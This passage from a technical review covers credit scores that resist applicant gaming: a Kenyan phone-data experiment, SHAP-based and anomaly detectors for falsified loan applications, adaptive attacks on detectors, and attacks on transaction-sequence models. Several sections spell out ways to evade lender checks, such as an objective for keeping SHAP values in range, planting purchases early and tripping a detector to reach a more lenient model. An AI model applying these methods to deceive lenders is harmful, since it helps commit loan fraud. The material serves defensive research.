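From November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers used the scores to predict income, performance on an intelligence test, marital status, technical skills and several measures of social and phone activity. For each target, they trained a robust rule and an ordinary rule that used the lasso. They limited both to three features so that people could understand them on a small screen. The weights for income, in cents per action, were as follows.

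| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Ordinary weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls by an eighth.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a secret or a disclosed rule. With a secret rule, participants learned only the target and the maximum reward, as in a black-box attack. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the weights, as in a white-box attack, and had a calculator with sliders that showed what each change would earn. Nobody who had seen the rule for a target later received a secret challenge for the same target.

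The table gives the root mean squared error for all targets together, in dollars. This error measures the gap between what the rule paid people and what they should have received.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, no incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast for a disclosed rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual result, secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual result, disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

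When nobody had a reason to game the rules, the robust rule's error was 8 cents (about 2%) higher than the ordinary rule's. For income alone, the difference was one cent. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 51 cents (11%) lower, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, its error was 19 cents lower, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

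Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one would increase a lender's error by 9.3%, the figure Björkegren and colleagues emphasise. Disclosing the robust rule increased its own error by 11%. By either measure, telling people how the score works adds about half as much error under the robust rule, which matters where applicants have a right to an explanation.

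Keeping the rule secret worked well over these few weeks. Participants who didn't know the rule mostly guessed wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the incentive. Once they knew the rule, 75% of the changes went with the incentive, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. But each challenge lasted less than a week, which was too short to learn a secret rule by trial and error, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did over several months.

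### Weak predictions and selected targets

The scores were poor predictors even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, which Björkegren and colleagues attribute to a small, fairly uniform sample and a short period of observation. The intelligence challenge was meant to pay $10 to people who scored above the median and nothing to the rest. Paying everyone $5 would therefore give an error of about $5.00, and nobody could game it. On the training data, the ordinary rule's error was $4.97 before any gaming, and the robust rule's forecast error with gaming was $4.98. The main results don't compare the disclosed rules with a flat payment, so it's unclear whether the rules did better.

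In simulations, removing the features that are easy to change also works almost as well as the robust rule. An income rule that used only the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change had an error of $3.60 whether or not people gamed it, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule under gaming. The difference might be larger for scores built on more informative data, because dropping a feature would discard more information.

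The choice of targets favoured the robust method. The researchers preferred targets for which the two rules differed substantially, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge in the appendix that such targets tend to be more sensitive to manipulation and may not be typical. A lender whose two rules are almost the same cannot reasonably expect the 11% gain.

The error forecasts in the table were accurate for the robust rule but far too high for the ordinary one, whose actual error when disclosed was $4.64, not the forecast $7.78. People responded less to deductions than to rewards, which the model does not allow for. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, even when it misjudges how much manipulation they would cause.

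Unlike the experiments in the earlier sections, this one tested real people who could adapt their behaviour to the exact rule in front of them. The researchers openly invited them to do so, and nobody risked a fraud charge or a closed account, so ordinary users may have gamed the rule more than they would with a lender. But a few dollars would not attract an organised fraudster. The experiment also provides little evidence about disclosing a neural network or tree ensemble, whose effects are much harder to convey with three weights and a slider.

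Technical problems were modest. The researchers lost one of the eight test weeks to a server failure, and until the last week a coding error slightly distorted their assumption about how much people's ability to game the scores varied. According to their final model, the median rule they used still achieved 90% of the available improvement. The results also held when they excluded people they had earlier paid to change the same behaviours.

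The paper has gone through several versions since November 2018. It was called *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) in the trial registry and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* in a 2023 version, and a later title added the word "robust". In the October 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work that had estimated such a rule and used it against real manipulation.

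### Retraining and competition between lenders

Lenders usually deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it on recent data. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues show how retraining can fail. The ordinary rule had a mean squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the gamed data shifted weight to other features, which people then gamed, and the error was 1,491. The next retraining roughly restored the original weights. The rules were still alternating after a thousand rounds, while the robust rule had an error of 6.9 from the start.

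Retraining on all the data collected so far works much better than retraining on only the latest round. The error fell to 10.1 by the third version and settled at 7.2, close to the robust rule's. A lender that keeps its old data can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring any costs, but only after two very expensive rounds.

Retraining can also undo the defence. When a lender reduces the weight on texts, people stop inflating them, so texts become more informative again and an ordinary regression on the new data may restore the weight. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, point out that a designer must be able to commit to the lower weight. They expect a competitive credit market to settle on whatever rule fits the current data best. A lender that kept the lower weight would produce cleaner data, and a competitor with access to similar data could exploit this by putting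 a higher weight on texts.

### When changing the score changes the risk

In the Kenyan experiment, every response to the score was gaming, because the researchers had fixed the targets beforehand and sending fewer texts for a week does not raise anyone's income. But borrowers can also respond to a credit score by becoming better risks. For example, paying down a debt improves the score and leaves the borrower more money for the next instalment.

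The model can be extended to cover this. Suppose that raising a behaviour by one unit increases the correct score by k, while the lender's weight on it is w. A person with γ = 1 raises the behaviour by w/c, so the score overstates the true improvement by

(w − k) × w/c

For texts, k is zero and the whole gain is false. If k equals w, the score stays accurate however much people respond, and the lender has no reason to reduce the weight. If k is larger than w, the score understates the effect of the change, and a higher weight would encourage people to change more.

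A lender cannot learn k from past loans. Borrowers with savings may repay more often because savings help them through a bad month, or because careful people both save and repay. Persuading somebody to save would make them a safer borrower only in the first case. Miller, Milli and Hardt made this argument in their 2020 paper *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the prospect of larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. Those savings may help them repay if they leave the money there, but if they withdraw it as soon as the loan arrives, the balance only served to raise their score. A lender could test whether such savings help customers repay by offering a randomly chosen group a reward for saving, as the Nairobi researchers did for calls and texts, and comparing that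 group's repayment rate with that of other customers.

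## Detecting manipulated loan applications with SHAP values

The defences in the earlier sections change the credit-scoring model, whereas anomaly detection adds a filter beside it. Researchers at the University of Twente combined the two approaches for peer-to-peer loans. Their detector uses SHAP values to send each application either to a standard model or to an adversarially trained one. How well this protects a lender depends on how often the detector is wrong and whether applicants can learn to avoid it.

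### How detectors recognise an unusual application

The simplest detectors measure how far a record lies from typical ones. Checking each feature separately misses odd combinations, as Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues point out in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024). Suppose income and credit-card limits have a correlation of ρ = 0.8. An applicant declares an income 1.5 standard deviations above average but has a card limit 1.5 below it. Neither value is rare. A distance that allows for the correlation combines the two deviations, a and b, as

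D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives D = 4.7 for the applicant, compared with 1.6 for somebody whose income and card limit are both 1.5 above average.

An isolation forest instead builds trees that each pick a feature and a threshold at random, split the records, and repeat until every record is alone. Records in sparse regions need fewer splits to isolate, so those with a low average across the trees are flagged as anomalies. The method is fast and needs no examples of fraud, but it mainly finds records that lie far from the rest. *AegisUI* (2026), which tested detectors on tampered screen layouts for AI agents, found that an isolation forest missed changes to one or two button labels because the altered records still lay among the ordinary ones. A modest overstatement of income would probably go undetected for the same reason.

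Autoencoders are neural networks that compress a record and then reconstruct it. The network in *AegisUI* compresses 18 features into 8 numbers and expands them again. It was trained only on ordinary records, so it reconstructs those well and others badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the error on ordinary training records, so about 5% of ordinary records will trigger a false alarm.

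SHAP values allow a detector to check how the model reached its score. Measured in log-odds, they add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average:

applicant's log-odds = average log-odds + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Itzhakev and colleagues record the lowest and highest SHAP value of each feature among genuine training records in each class, such as "approve". They flag a new record if any of its SHAP values falls outside that feature's range for the class the model assigned it. The table shows how this could work for a lender with a cut-off of 20% and an average log-odds of −1.5.

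| Feature | Range among approved borrowers | True record | Income heavily overstated | Three smaller lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income | −0.40 to 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Housing costs | −0.20 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Years in current job | −0.25 to 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Bureau record | −0.80 to 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability of default | | 25% | 17% | 17% |

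The model rejects the true application but would approve either false one. The detector flags the first false application because income accounts for a larger share of its score than it did for any approved borrower. It misses the second, even though both false applications have the same score.

On a logistic scorecard, checking SHAP values would add nothing to a range check on the features themselves, because a feature's SHAP value is normally its weight times its distance from the average. SHAP values add information only when one feature's effect depends on others, as in neural networks and tree ensembles.

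Comparing an application with a single class can help any of these detectors. If a refused applicant adds a little to their income, their record still resembles those of other refused applicants, so it looks ordinary in the lender's full data but may stand out among approved borrowers.

A range check should raise few false alarms if the lender has plenty of data. If new honest applicants come from the same population as 10,000 past ones, the chance that a given SHAP value falls outside the past range is at most 2 in 10,001. With 40 features, at most about 0.8% of honest applicants would trigger an alarm. However, one unusual borrower in the training data widens the permitted range for everybody.

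### What follows an alarm

A lender can reject a flagged application, ask for documents or score it with another model. Rejection takes little effort but turns away honest applicants whose circumstances are unusual. Asking for documents takes time but provides information that the application did not contain. A second model gives an instant decision, though it relies on the same data, which may be false.

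In *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018) proposed showing an expert the features that a model's decision depends on, so that the expert can verify them. Several of the researchers worked at the insurer AXA, and they give age and salary as examples of information an applicant might be tempted to falsify. In the table above, the expert would see declared income listed first and ask for a payslip.

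### The switch between two models

In *Explaining to defend*, Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network in the ordinary way and a second, robust network on manipulated examples. Their detector examines the SHAP values and sends suspicious applications to the robust network and the rest to the standard one.

On clean data, the combination had an AUC 0.0541 higher than that of adversarial training alone, with identical robustness under attack. Straus and colleagues' abstract gives no error rates for the detector and mentions no attack designed against the switch, so it is evidence only about the attacks they ran.

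If the switch is exactly as robust as the adversarially trained network, the detector must have redirected nearly all the manipulated records, unless the ones it missed happened not to affect the result. So the manipulations in the test were probably easy to recognise. Applications manipulated to look ordinary would be harder to detect.

The gain on clean data also depends on how much adversarial training had lowered the AUC. Unless mixing two models improves the ranking by itself, the switch cannot do better than the standard network, so adversarial training must have lowered the AUC by at least about 0.054. That is more than four times the largest drop from FGSM training in the Prosper tests. A lender whose AUC fell as little as it did in those tests would gain little from a switch.

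The protection depends on the detector, because any manipulated application it misses goes to the standard, undefended model. Suppose manipulation succeeds 90% of the time against the standard model and 20% of the time against the robust one. If the detector sends 90% of manipulated applications to the robust model, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90%, or 27%. If an adaptive attacker evades the detector often enough that it redirects only 30%, the success rate rises to 69%.

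Some applicants might benefit from triggering an alarm. In the earlier Twente experiment on Lending Club loans, the FGSM-trained transformer refused fewer defaulters with unaltered applications than the standard one did, so it would have approved at least some of those the standard model refused. If a lender used the FGSM-trained model only for flagged applications, an applicant could enter something odd on purpose to reach the more lenient model. A lender can prevent this by approving a flagged application only if both models approve it, but then honest applicants flagged by mistake are more likely to be refused.

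### When manipulation is rare

Because fraud is rare, many of these detectors' alarms are false, as in the earlier mortgage example, where only about one alarm in eight was correct. Suppose 1% of 100,000 applications are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 900 of the 1,000 manipulated applications and flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so only 900 of its 5,850 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

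Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last 10% of manipulations.

| Honest applications flagged | Manipulated applications caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

Even if a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate caught every manipulation, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. This share rises with the amount of fraud. If a broker's trick spreads until 10% of applications are manipulated, two in three of the original detector's alarms are correct.

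False alarms do less harm when the lender switches flagged applications to the robust model than when it rejects them outright. Suppose the standard and robust models disagree about one honest applicant in ten. Using the robust model for everybody would change 9,900 decisions, while using it only after an alarm would change about 495. A switch can therefore preserve performance on honest applications even with a mediocre detector. With the same detector, a lender that rejected every flagged application would turn away 4,950 honest people to stop 900 manipulated applications.

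This problem can be hard to see in published results. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai first proposed detecting attacks through SHAP values in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019). They trained a neural network to recognise the SHAP values of manipulated images. Their detector had an AUC of about 0.97 and did about as well on types of attack missing from its training data. But manipulated images made up almost half of each test set. AUC does not depend on that proportion, so an AUC of 0.97 does not show what fraction of alarms would be correct when manipulation is rare.

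### Tests on tables

Itzhakev and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to lenders because they used tabular data, though none of it was about credit. The three datasets described Twitter users labelled hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and video streams. The researchers tested seven attacks on four kinds of tree ensemble. Two of the attacks query the model repeatedly, starting from a heavily altered record that it misclassifies and working back towards the original. The other five use a substitute neural network to create the altered record, then submit it to the target model once.

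The autoencoders wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 4.99% of genuine records, depending on the dataset and class, and the researchers set the isolation forests to the same false-alarm rates. At those rates, the forests caught every record from one of the querying attacks on the Twitter data and 95–97% on the patient data, but at most about a quarter on the video data. Both detectors did much worse against forgeries made on a substitute model. When the attacker chose which features to change by their importance, the detectors caught fewer than 30% on the patient data and almost none on the video data.

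Applicants cannot carry out the attacks that are easy to detect. On the Twitter data, the two querying attacks needed about 300 and 120,000 queries per record and altered around 103 features, whereas the forgeries needed one submission and altered about seven features. If 1% of applications were manipulated, and a detector caught a quarter of them but wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

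The SHAP check was erratic. The table gives the percentage of successful manipulations that the check flagged for two of the four kinds of model. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates among the five forgery attacks.

| Data and model | Boundary attack (querying) | HopSkipJump (querying) | Forged on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users, boosted trees | 100.0 | 96.7 | 25.6–100.0 |
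| Twitter users, random forest | 63.2 | 30.8 | 50.0–100.0 |
| Patients, boosted trees | 29.0 | 19.4 | 1.8–10.8 |
| Patients, random forest | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0–4.0 |
| Video streams, boosted trees | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.4–90.3 |
| Video streams, random forest | 66.6 | 87.6 | 0.0–79.0 |

The SHAP check was nearly useless on the patient data, even against the attack that isolation forests caught almost every time, but on the video data it caught up to 90% of some forgeries that the other detectors missed. SHAP values can therefore reveal manipulation in records that look ordinary, but a detection rate measured on one model does not carry over to another, even with the same data.

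None of the seven attacks tried to avoid the detectors. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that does something close to this. They trained an autoencoder that can also generate realistic records, then altered a record's compressed version instead of its features. The rebuilt record tends to keep the usual relationships between columns. They judge the attack by how many of its forgeries remain statistically indistinguishable from real data, a property that defeats detectors based on distance or reconstruction error.

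The best recent figures come from network security. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that a SHAP-based detector missed 0.96% of DeepFool attacks, compared with 33.5% for a baseline. Standard attacks such as DeepFool and FGSM are not designed to evade a detector, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would catch an attacker who adapts to it.

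Detectors can also fail completely. In *CatBack* (2025), an isolation forest flagged none of the manipulated records in one dataset, but flagged 520 of about 25,500 ordinary ones. DBSCAN, which flags records outside dense clusters, flagged more than half of the ordinary records. The attacker had planted the manipulated records in the training data, which is poisoning rather than evasion, but the detection task is much the same.

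### Ten detectors that failed on images

Research on images has a longer record of testing detectors against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained detector or its exact training data.

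An attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five made the model no more robust, three helped slightly and two helped only on simple images. Six worked less well than their inventors believed even when the attacker used a strong attack without knowing about the detector.

The least effective detectors used a second neural network to recognise manipulated images. On handwritten digits, two such detectors caught about 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker who did know evaded both every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Attackers with partial knowledge often succeeded too, because they could build a similar detector and practise on it.

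Fidel and colleagues' SHAP detector is also a second neural network. They left attacks designed against it to future work and said such attacks would be difficult because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable. That hinders only gradient attacks. An evolutionary search like the one used on Lending Club loans could calculate each candidate record's SHAP values and discard any record the detector would flag.

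Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of genuine inputs. This figure is far more useful to a lender than accuracy, because a detector that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate if 1% of applications were manipulated.

### How to test a detector properly

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors, and defeated them all. Nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their inventors. The successful attacks used only well-known tools, so the problem was how researchers had designed their tests.

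Their advice amounts to seven rules, given here with their application to a SHAP-based switch:

1. Start with the simplest attack and add to it only when it fails.
2. Attack the whole defence. A search should run every candidate application through the SHAP calculation, the detector and whichever model then scores it.
3. Find the part on which the defence depends. In a switch this is the detector, because the undefended model decides whenever there is no alarm.
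4. Choose a goal that is easy to pursue. The attacker could try to imitate one particular good borrower instead of merely lowering the score.
5. Make sure that progress towards the goal is progress towards a successful attack.
6. Try several search methods, including some that need no gradient.
7. If the defence includes adversarial training, generate the training examples with a strong attack on the complete defence.

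The fifth rule is easy to break. One of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class, much like Itzhakev and colleagues' method. Its inventors' attack tried to get past all the detectors except the one for the true class, although only the detector for the predicted class could raise an alarm. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, which cut the share of images that the defence handled correctly from 30% to 11% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

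Another defence rejected inputs that were too close to the model's decision boundary or too far from it. Its inventors attacked it using a complicated four-part objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead manipulated each image heavily, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. The defence misclassified every image and detected none of the attacks. A dishonest loan applicant could similarly look for an income high enough for approval but low enough to seem normal.

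For the SHAP range check, an adaptive attack could minimise

s(x′) + λ · Σ max(0, lᵢ − φᵢ(x′), φᵢ(x′) − uᵢ)

where s is the standard model's log-odds of default, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the permitted range for each SHAP value φᵢ. The second term is zero when no SHAP value is out of range, and λ sets its importance. The attack must also obey the feature constraints. The three smaller lies in the first table are a solution of this kind.

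Tramèr and colleagues insist that testers must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. Reusing an attack that defeated an older defence is only a first check, because it is always possible to build a weak defence that blocks one particular attack. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack should come after the defence is final, and that a tester who runs several attacks should count the most successful one for each input. If an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, the tester has usually not adapted it properly.

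### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that flagging a manipulated input is closely related to classifying it correctly, though flagging seems easier. If a model with a detector either flags or correctly classifies every input altered by up to a distance ε, it can be turned into a model without a detector that correctly classifies every input altered by up to ε/2.

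Suppose a lender's system resists every misstatement of income up to $10,000, and correctly classifies the true application of somebody who earns $60,000 without raising an alarm. The applicant declares $65,000, and the detector raises an alarm. The new model then searches versions of the application with incomes from $60,000 to $70,000 until it finds one that raises no alarm, and uses the original system's decision on that version. It will always find one, because the true application is in that range. The version it finds raises no alarm and is within $10,000 of the true income, so the original system's decision on it must be correct.

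With many features, the search would take too long to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seem to limit the robustness of today's classifiers. A detector's results are therefore suspect if they appear to imply an extraordinarily robust classifier. Of 14 published image detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One reported 75% accuracy under attack, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the distance, where the best real classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

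This check is less revealing for loans because credit-scoring models make many ordinary errors. Tramèr calculates a lower limit on accuracy under attack by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. With 5% false alarms, 10% missed attacks and 30% ordinary errors, the limit is 55%. That is unsurprising, since adversarially trained networks in TabularBench refused up to 70% of defaulters under attack. An exaggerated claim about a loan detector could easily pass the check, so lenders need a direct adaptive test.

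The proof also requires a proper distance, which must be the same in both directions. It still holds if some features are fixed or every record must obey the instalment formula, provided that the search considers only valid records. It does not hold for effort-based budgets if inventing $10,000 of income takes more effort than concealing it. The earlier problem of measuring distance in a table also applies to the proof, and *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) raises it again.

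### Checking the facts behind an application

The findings on images apply to a lender's detector if it uses only the application. An applicant who earns $60,000 and declares $70,000 may submit the same record as someone who earns $70,000. Their SHAP values will then be identical, and no calculation on those records can tell the two applicants apart.

A bank feed or a tax record can reveal a manipulated application because it adds information that is not in the application. Tramèr's result therefore does not limit what the lender can learn from it. An image classifier usually has no equivalent, because nobody can ask for the original photograph. An applicant can forge documents, but then has to deceive two checks that work in different ways, and the second forgery costs money.

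This makes even a poor detector useful for choosing which applicants to check. In the example with 5,850 alarms, 100 checks of random applicants would uncover one manipulation, while 100 checks of applicants who triggered an alarm would uncover about 15. An honest applicant flagged by mistake would lose some time on the check rather than be refused the loan.

SHAP values could also help to choose the document, but manipulation changes them too. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measures how far attacks shift the SHAP values that security analysts use to understand alerts. A large shift makes an attack easier to detect, but it may point the analyst to the wrong feature. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a partial remedy for models that combine many votes, each based on a random subset of the features. If an attacker changes no more than a set number of features, the method guarantees that at least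 a certain number of the changed features will be among those ranked most important. If that guaranteed number is above zero, an underwriter who checked every feature on the list would examine at least one false entry.

A lender that verifies only flagged applications cannot see what the detector misses, so it should also verify a random sample of unflagged ones. In the example, 100 of the 94,150 unflagged applications are manipulated, so verifying 2,000 would uncover about two. If applicants had learned to avoid the detector and it now caught only 30% of manipulations, a sample of the same size would uncover about 15.

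## Defending models that read transaction histories and loan descriptions

A transaction history supplied by a bank is harder to falsify than a declared income, because the bank keeps the record. But customers decide what to buy, and those who know a lender will score their transactions can add purchases to improve their score. On some lending platforms, borrowers also write the loan description and can word it however they like. Tests on models that use such data provide the best evidence on another defence, keeping the model secret.

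### How purchases become a score

An ordinary credit-scoring model receives summaries of a customer's transactions, such as average monthly spending. A sequence model receives the transactions themselves. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe one that the digital bank Nubank uses in credit decisions for more than 100 million customers. Nubank built it in three stages:

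1. Software converts each transaction into about 14 tokens, the units that the model processes. Separate tokens record whether money came in or went out, which of 21 ranges the amount falls in, and the month, day and weekday. The rest spell out the description.
2. A transformer trains on these tokens by predicting each one from those before it. It picks up common spending patterns this way without any data on defaults.
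3. The bank then trains the transformer on repayment outcomes, together with a second network that handles 291 conventional features such as credit-bureau scores. The result is a single probability of serious late payment.

The AUC was 1.25% higher than that of boosted trees trained on the conventional features alone. Revolut trained a similar model on 24 billion events from 26 million users. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) report that the model's AUC for credit scoring was 12.4% higher than that of a specialised model. Visa and the fraud-detection company Featurespace have also trained models on consumer transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026).

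Neither bank's paper reports a test against customers who deliberately alter their histories. The closest is a check at Revolut, where the latest events sometimes arrive too late for the model to use. When Ostroukhov and colleagues removed these events, the AUC for credit scoring fell by no more than 0.9%. A lender might therefore be able to ignore purchases made just before an application with little loss in AUC. But the test covered only ordinary delays in receiving data, and a customer who plans ahead could start altering their history earlier.

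### What a customer can change

Customers cannot edit purchases that the bank has already recorded, but they can add new ones. Transaction categories such as "pharmacy" and "cash machine" have no intermediate values, so the perturbation budget (the limit on an attacker's changes) is usually a number of transactions. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) contrasts these attacks with attacks on share-price forecasts, which spread small changes over many values.

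Gradient attacks still work with one extra step. The model represents each type of merchant as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker shifts those numbers in the direction that changes the score most, then picks the real merchant type whose embedding is closest to the result.

Added purchases may also push older ones out of the model's input. In their main tests, Braithwaite and colleagues limited the input to 2,048 tokens, which covers about 146 transactions at 14 tokens each. A customer who made 50 tiny purchases would push out 50 older transactions. The Nubank researchers did not test this as an attack, but when they added a less informative source of transactions, it displaced more useful ones and made predictions worse. Revolut's model keeps the latest 6,500 events, so hiding anything from it this way would take far more purchases.

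### The first attacks on transaction histories

Researchers at Skoltech, a university in Moscow, and the Russian bank Sber attacked models trained on four datasets from three financial institutions (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, 2021). Two datasets were used to predict a client's age group, one to predict which clients would leave, and one to predict default on consumer credit. For the default data, the paper lists 332,216 clients, 3.1 million transactions and an average history of 268 transactions. These figures are inconsistent, because 3.1 million transactions would average only about nine per client.

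The main model was a GRU, a neural network that processes transactions one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. In most tests, the attacker did not have the lender's model and practised on a substitute trained on data from other clients of the same institution.

The researchers chose transactions in two main ways. One was the gradient method just described. The other, called Sampling Fool, starts with a language model trained on transaction histories instead of sentences. This model generates purchases that would be plausible in a given history, and the attacker keeps the candidate that most damages the substitute's prediction. Each method had one version that replaced transactions anywhere in the history and another that only added them at the end.

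Fursov and colleagues' tables only partly support their conclusion that changing no more than two transactions on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. When they compared attacks made through a substitute model, those limited to two transactions reached that level only twice, both on age data, where they changed 88% and 91% of predictions. The default model was harder to fool, as the table shows by giving the percentage of predictions that changed.

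| Attack on the default data | With the lender's own model | With a substitute of the same design | With a substitute of another design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, replacing transactions | 98 | 33 | 24 |
| Gradient, six added at the end | 86 | 56 | 36 |
| Language model, replacing transactions | 21 | 22 | 16 |
| Language model, six added at the end | 20 | 27 | 35 |

The first two columns are for the GRU. In the last column, the target was another recurrent network and the substitute was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns.

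A lender cannot treat these percentages as the share of bad borrowers who would get a loan. The attacks tried to make every prediction wrong, so they also made good clients look like defaulters, which no applicant would want. The results do not separate the two groups, and defaulters are normally the smaller one.

The amount spent mattered little. When the attack added a single purchase on one of the age datasets, it changed 91% of predictions with a spending limit of 300 and 96% with a limit of 100,000 (the paper doesn't state the currency). These rates are well above the 53% achieved with four added purchases against the GRU on the same data through a substitute model, so this test probably either used a different target or gave the attacker the model itself. Still, the small effect of the limit suggests that the model relied mainly on the type of merchant, and a customer can usually buy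 something cheap from a merchant of a given type.

### Adversarial training and a separate detector

Fursov and colleagues then tried two defences. For adversarial training, they added forged histories to the training data and continued training the model. On an age dataset with 6,886 clients, about 15,000 forged histories were enough to make the model resist most individual attacks, though the Sampling Fool attack still worked.

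The second defence was a detector, another GRU trained to tell forged histories from real ones. Half the histories in the test were forged, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the detector's accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, replacing | 49.3 | 94.6 | 80.0 | 95.3 |
| Gradient, added at the end | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
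| Language model, replacing | 50.0 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 42.2 |
| Language model, added at the end | 99.8 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 98.8 |

Both defences did badly against replacements drawn from the language model, probably because these look like normal shopping. On the first age dataset, 80% of the merchant types that this attack inserted already appeared in the client's history. For gradient additions at the end, the figure was only 11%, and that attack repeatedly used the same few merchant types, which a model or detector can easily learn to recognise as signs of an attack.

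A customer could not carry out the attack that still worked, because it rewrites past purchases. The detector caught nearly all additions at the end of the history, including those from the language model, but it may have learned to look for a sudden change in the last few transactions. A customer could make the planted purchases and then shop normally for a month before applying. The planted purchases would then sit in the middle of the history, and the researchers did not test whether the detector would catch them there.

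The attacker also did not adapt to the adversarial training. The forged histories came from a substitute model that had not been adversarially trained, although an attacker who knew about the defence could train the substitute in the same way. If only 1% of histories were forged, even a detector with 98.8% accuracy on both forged and genuine histories would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

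### A contest between attackers and defenders

Some of these limits disappear when attackers and defenders are different people competing against each other. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Natekin and colleagues (2023) organised a competition in which models predicted credit default from a year of bank transactions. About 4% of customers defaulted, and every customer had at least 300 transactions.

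- Attackers could change up to ten transactions per customer. Each amount had to stay within the normal range for that type of merchant. They scored points by lowering the AUC of a GRU to which they had full access.
- Defenders received the same GRU and a small sample of labelled customers, and had to build a more robust model. Their score was the harmonic mean of the AUC on clean and attacked data, which is low if either AUC is low.
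- The ten best entrants on each side then entered a tournament with two solutions each. The organisers ran every attack against every defended model, and the attackers had no access to those models.

The attack track drew 58 participants and 649 submissions, and the defence track drew 42 participants. With full access, the best attackers lowered the GRU's AUC from about 0.6 to about 0.2, so it usually ranked defaulters as safer than repayers. The attack took them about two weeks, so Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that a bank has about that long to respond if its model leaks.

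The winning attacker used a simple search that tried 10,000 possible changes at each step, kept the 100 that did the most damage, and continued until it had used all ten allowed changes. The winner also practised on 100 boosted-tree models, each trained on a different selection of features, to prepare for opponents who had stopped using the GRU.

Defenders also improved over their first two weeks but made no progress in the last month. In the tournament, their models scored close to the organisers' simple baseline, which averages the GRU's predictions over nine random samples of each history. The attacks also did little damage. In the second round, the average fall in AUC ranged from almost nothing to about 0.05.

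The rules unrealistically favoured the attackers by letting them rewrite old transactions. The attackers could also raise the scores of safe customers' histories and lower those of risky ones, and an AUC of 0.2 is hard to reach without doing both.

### Which defences lasted

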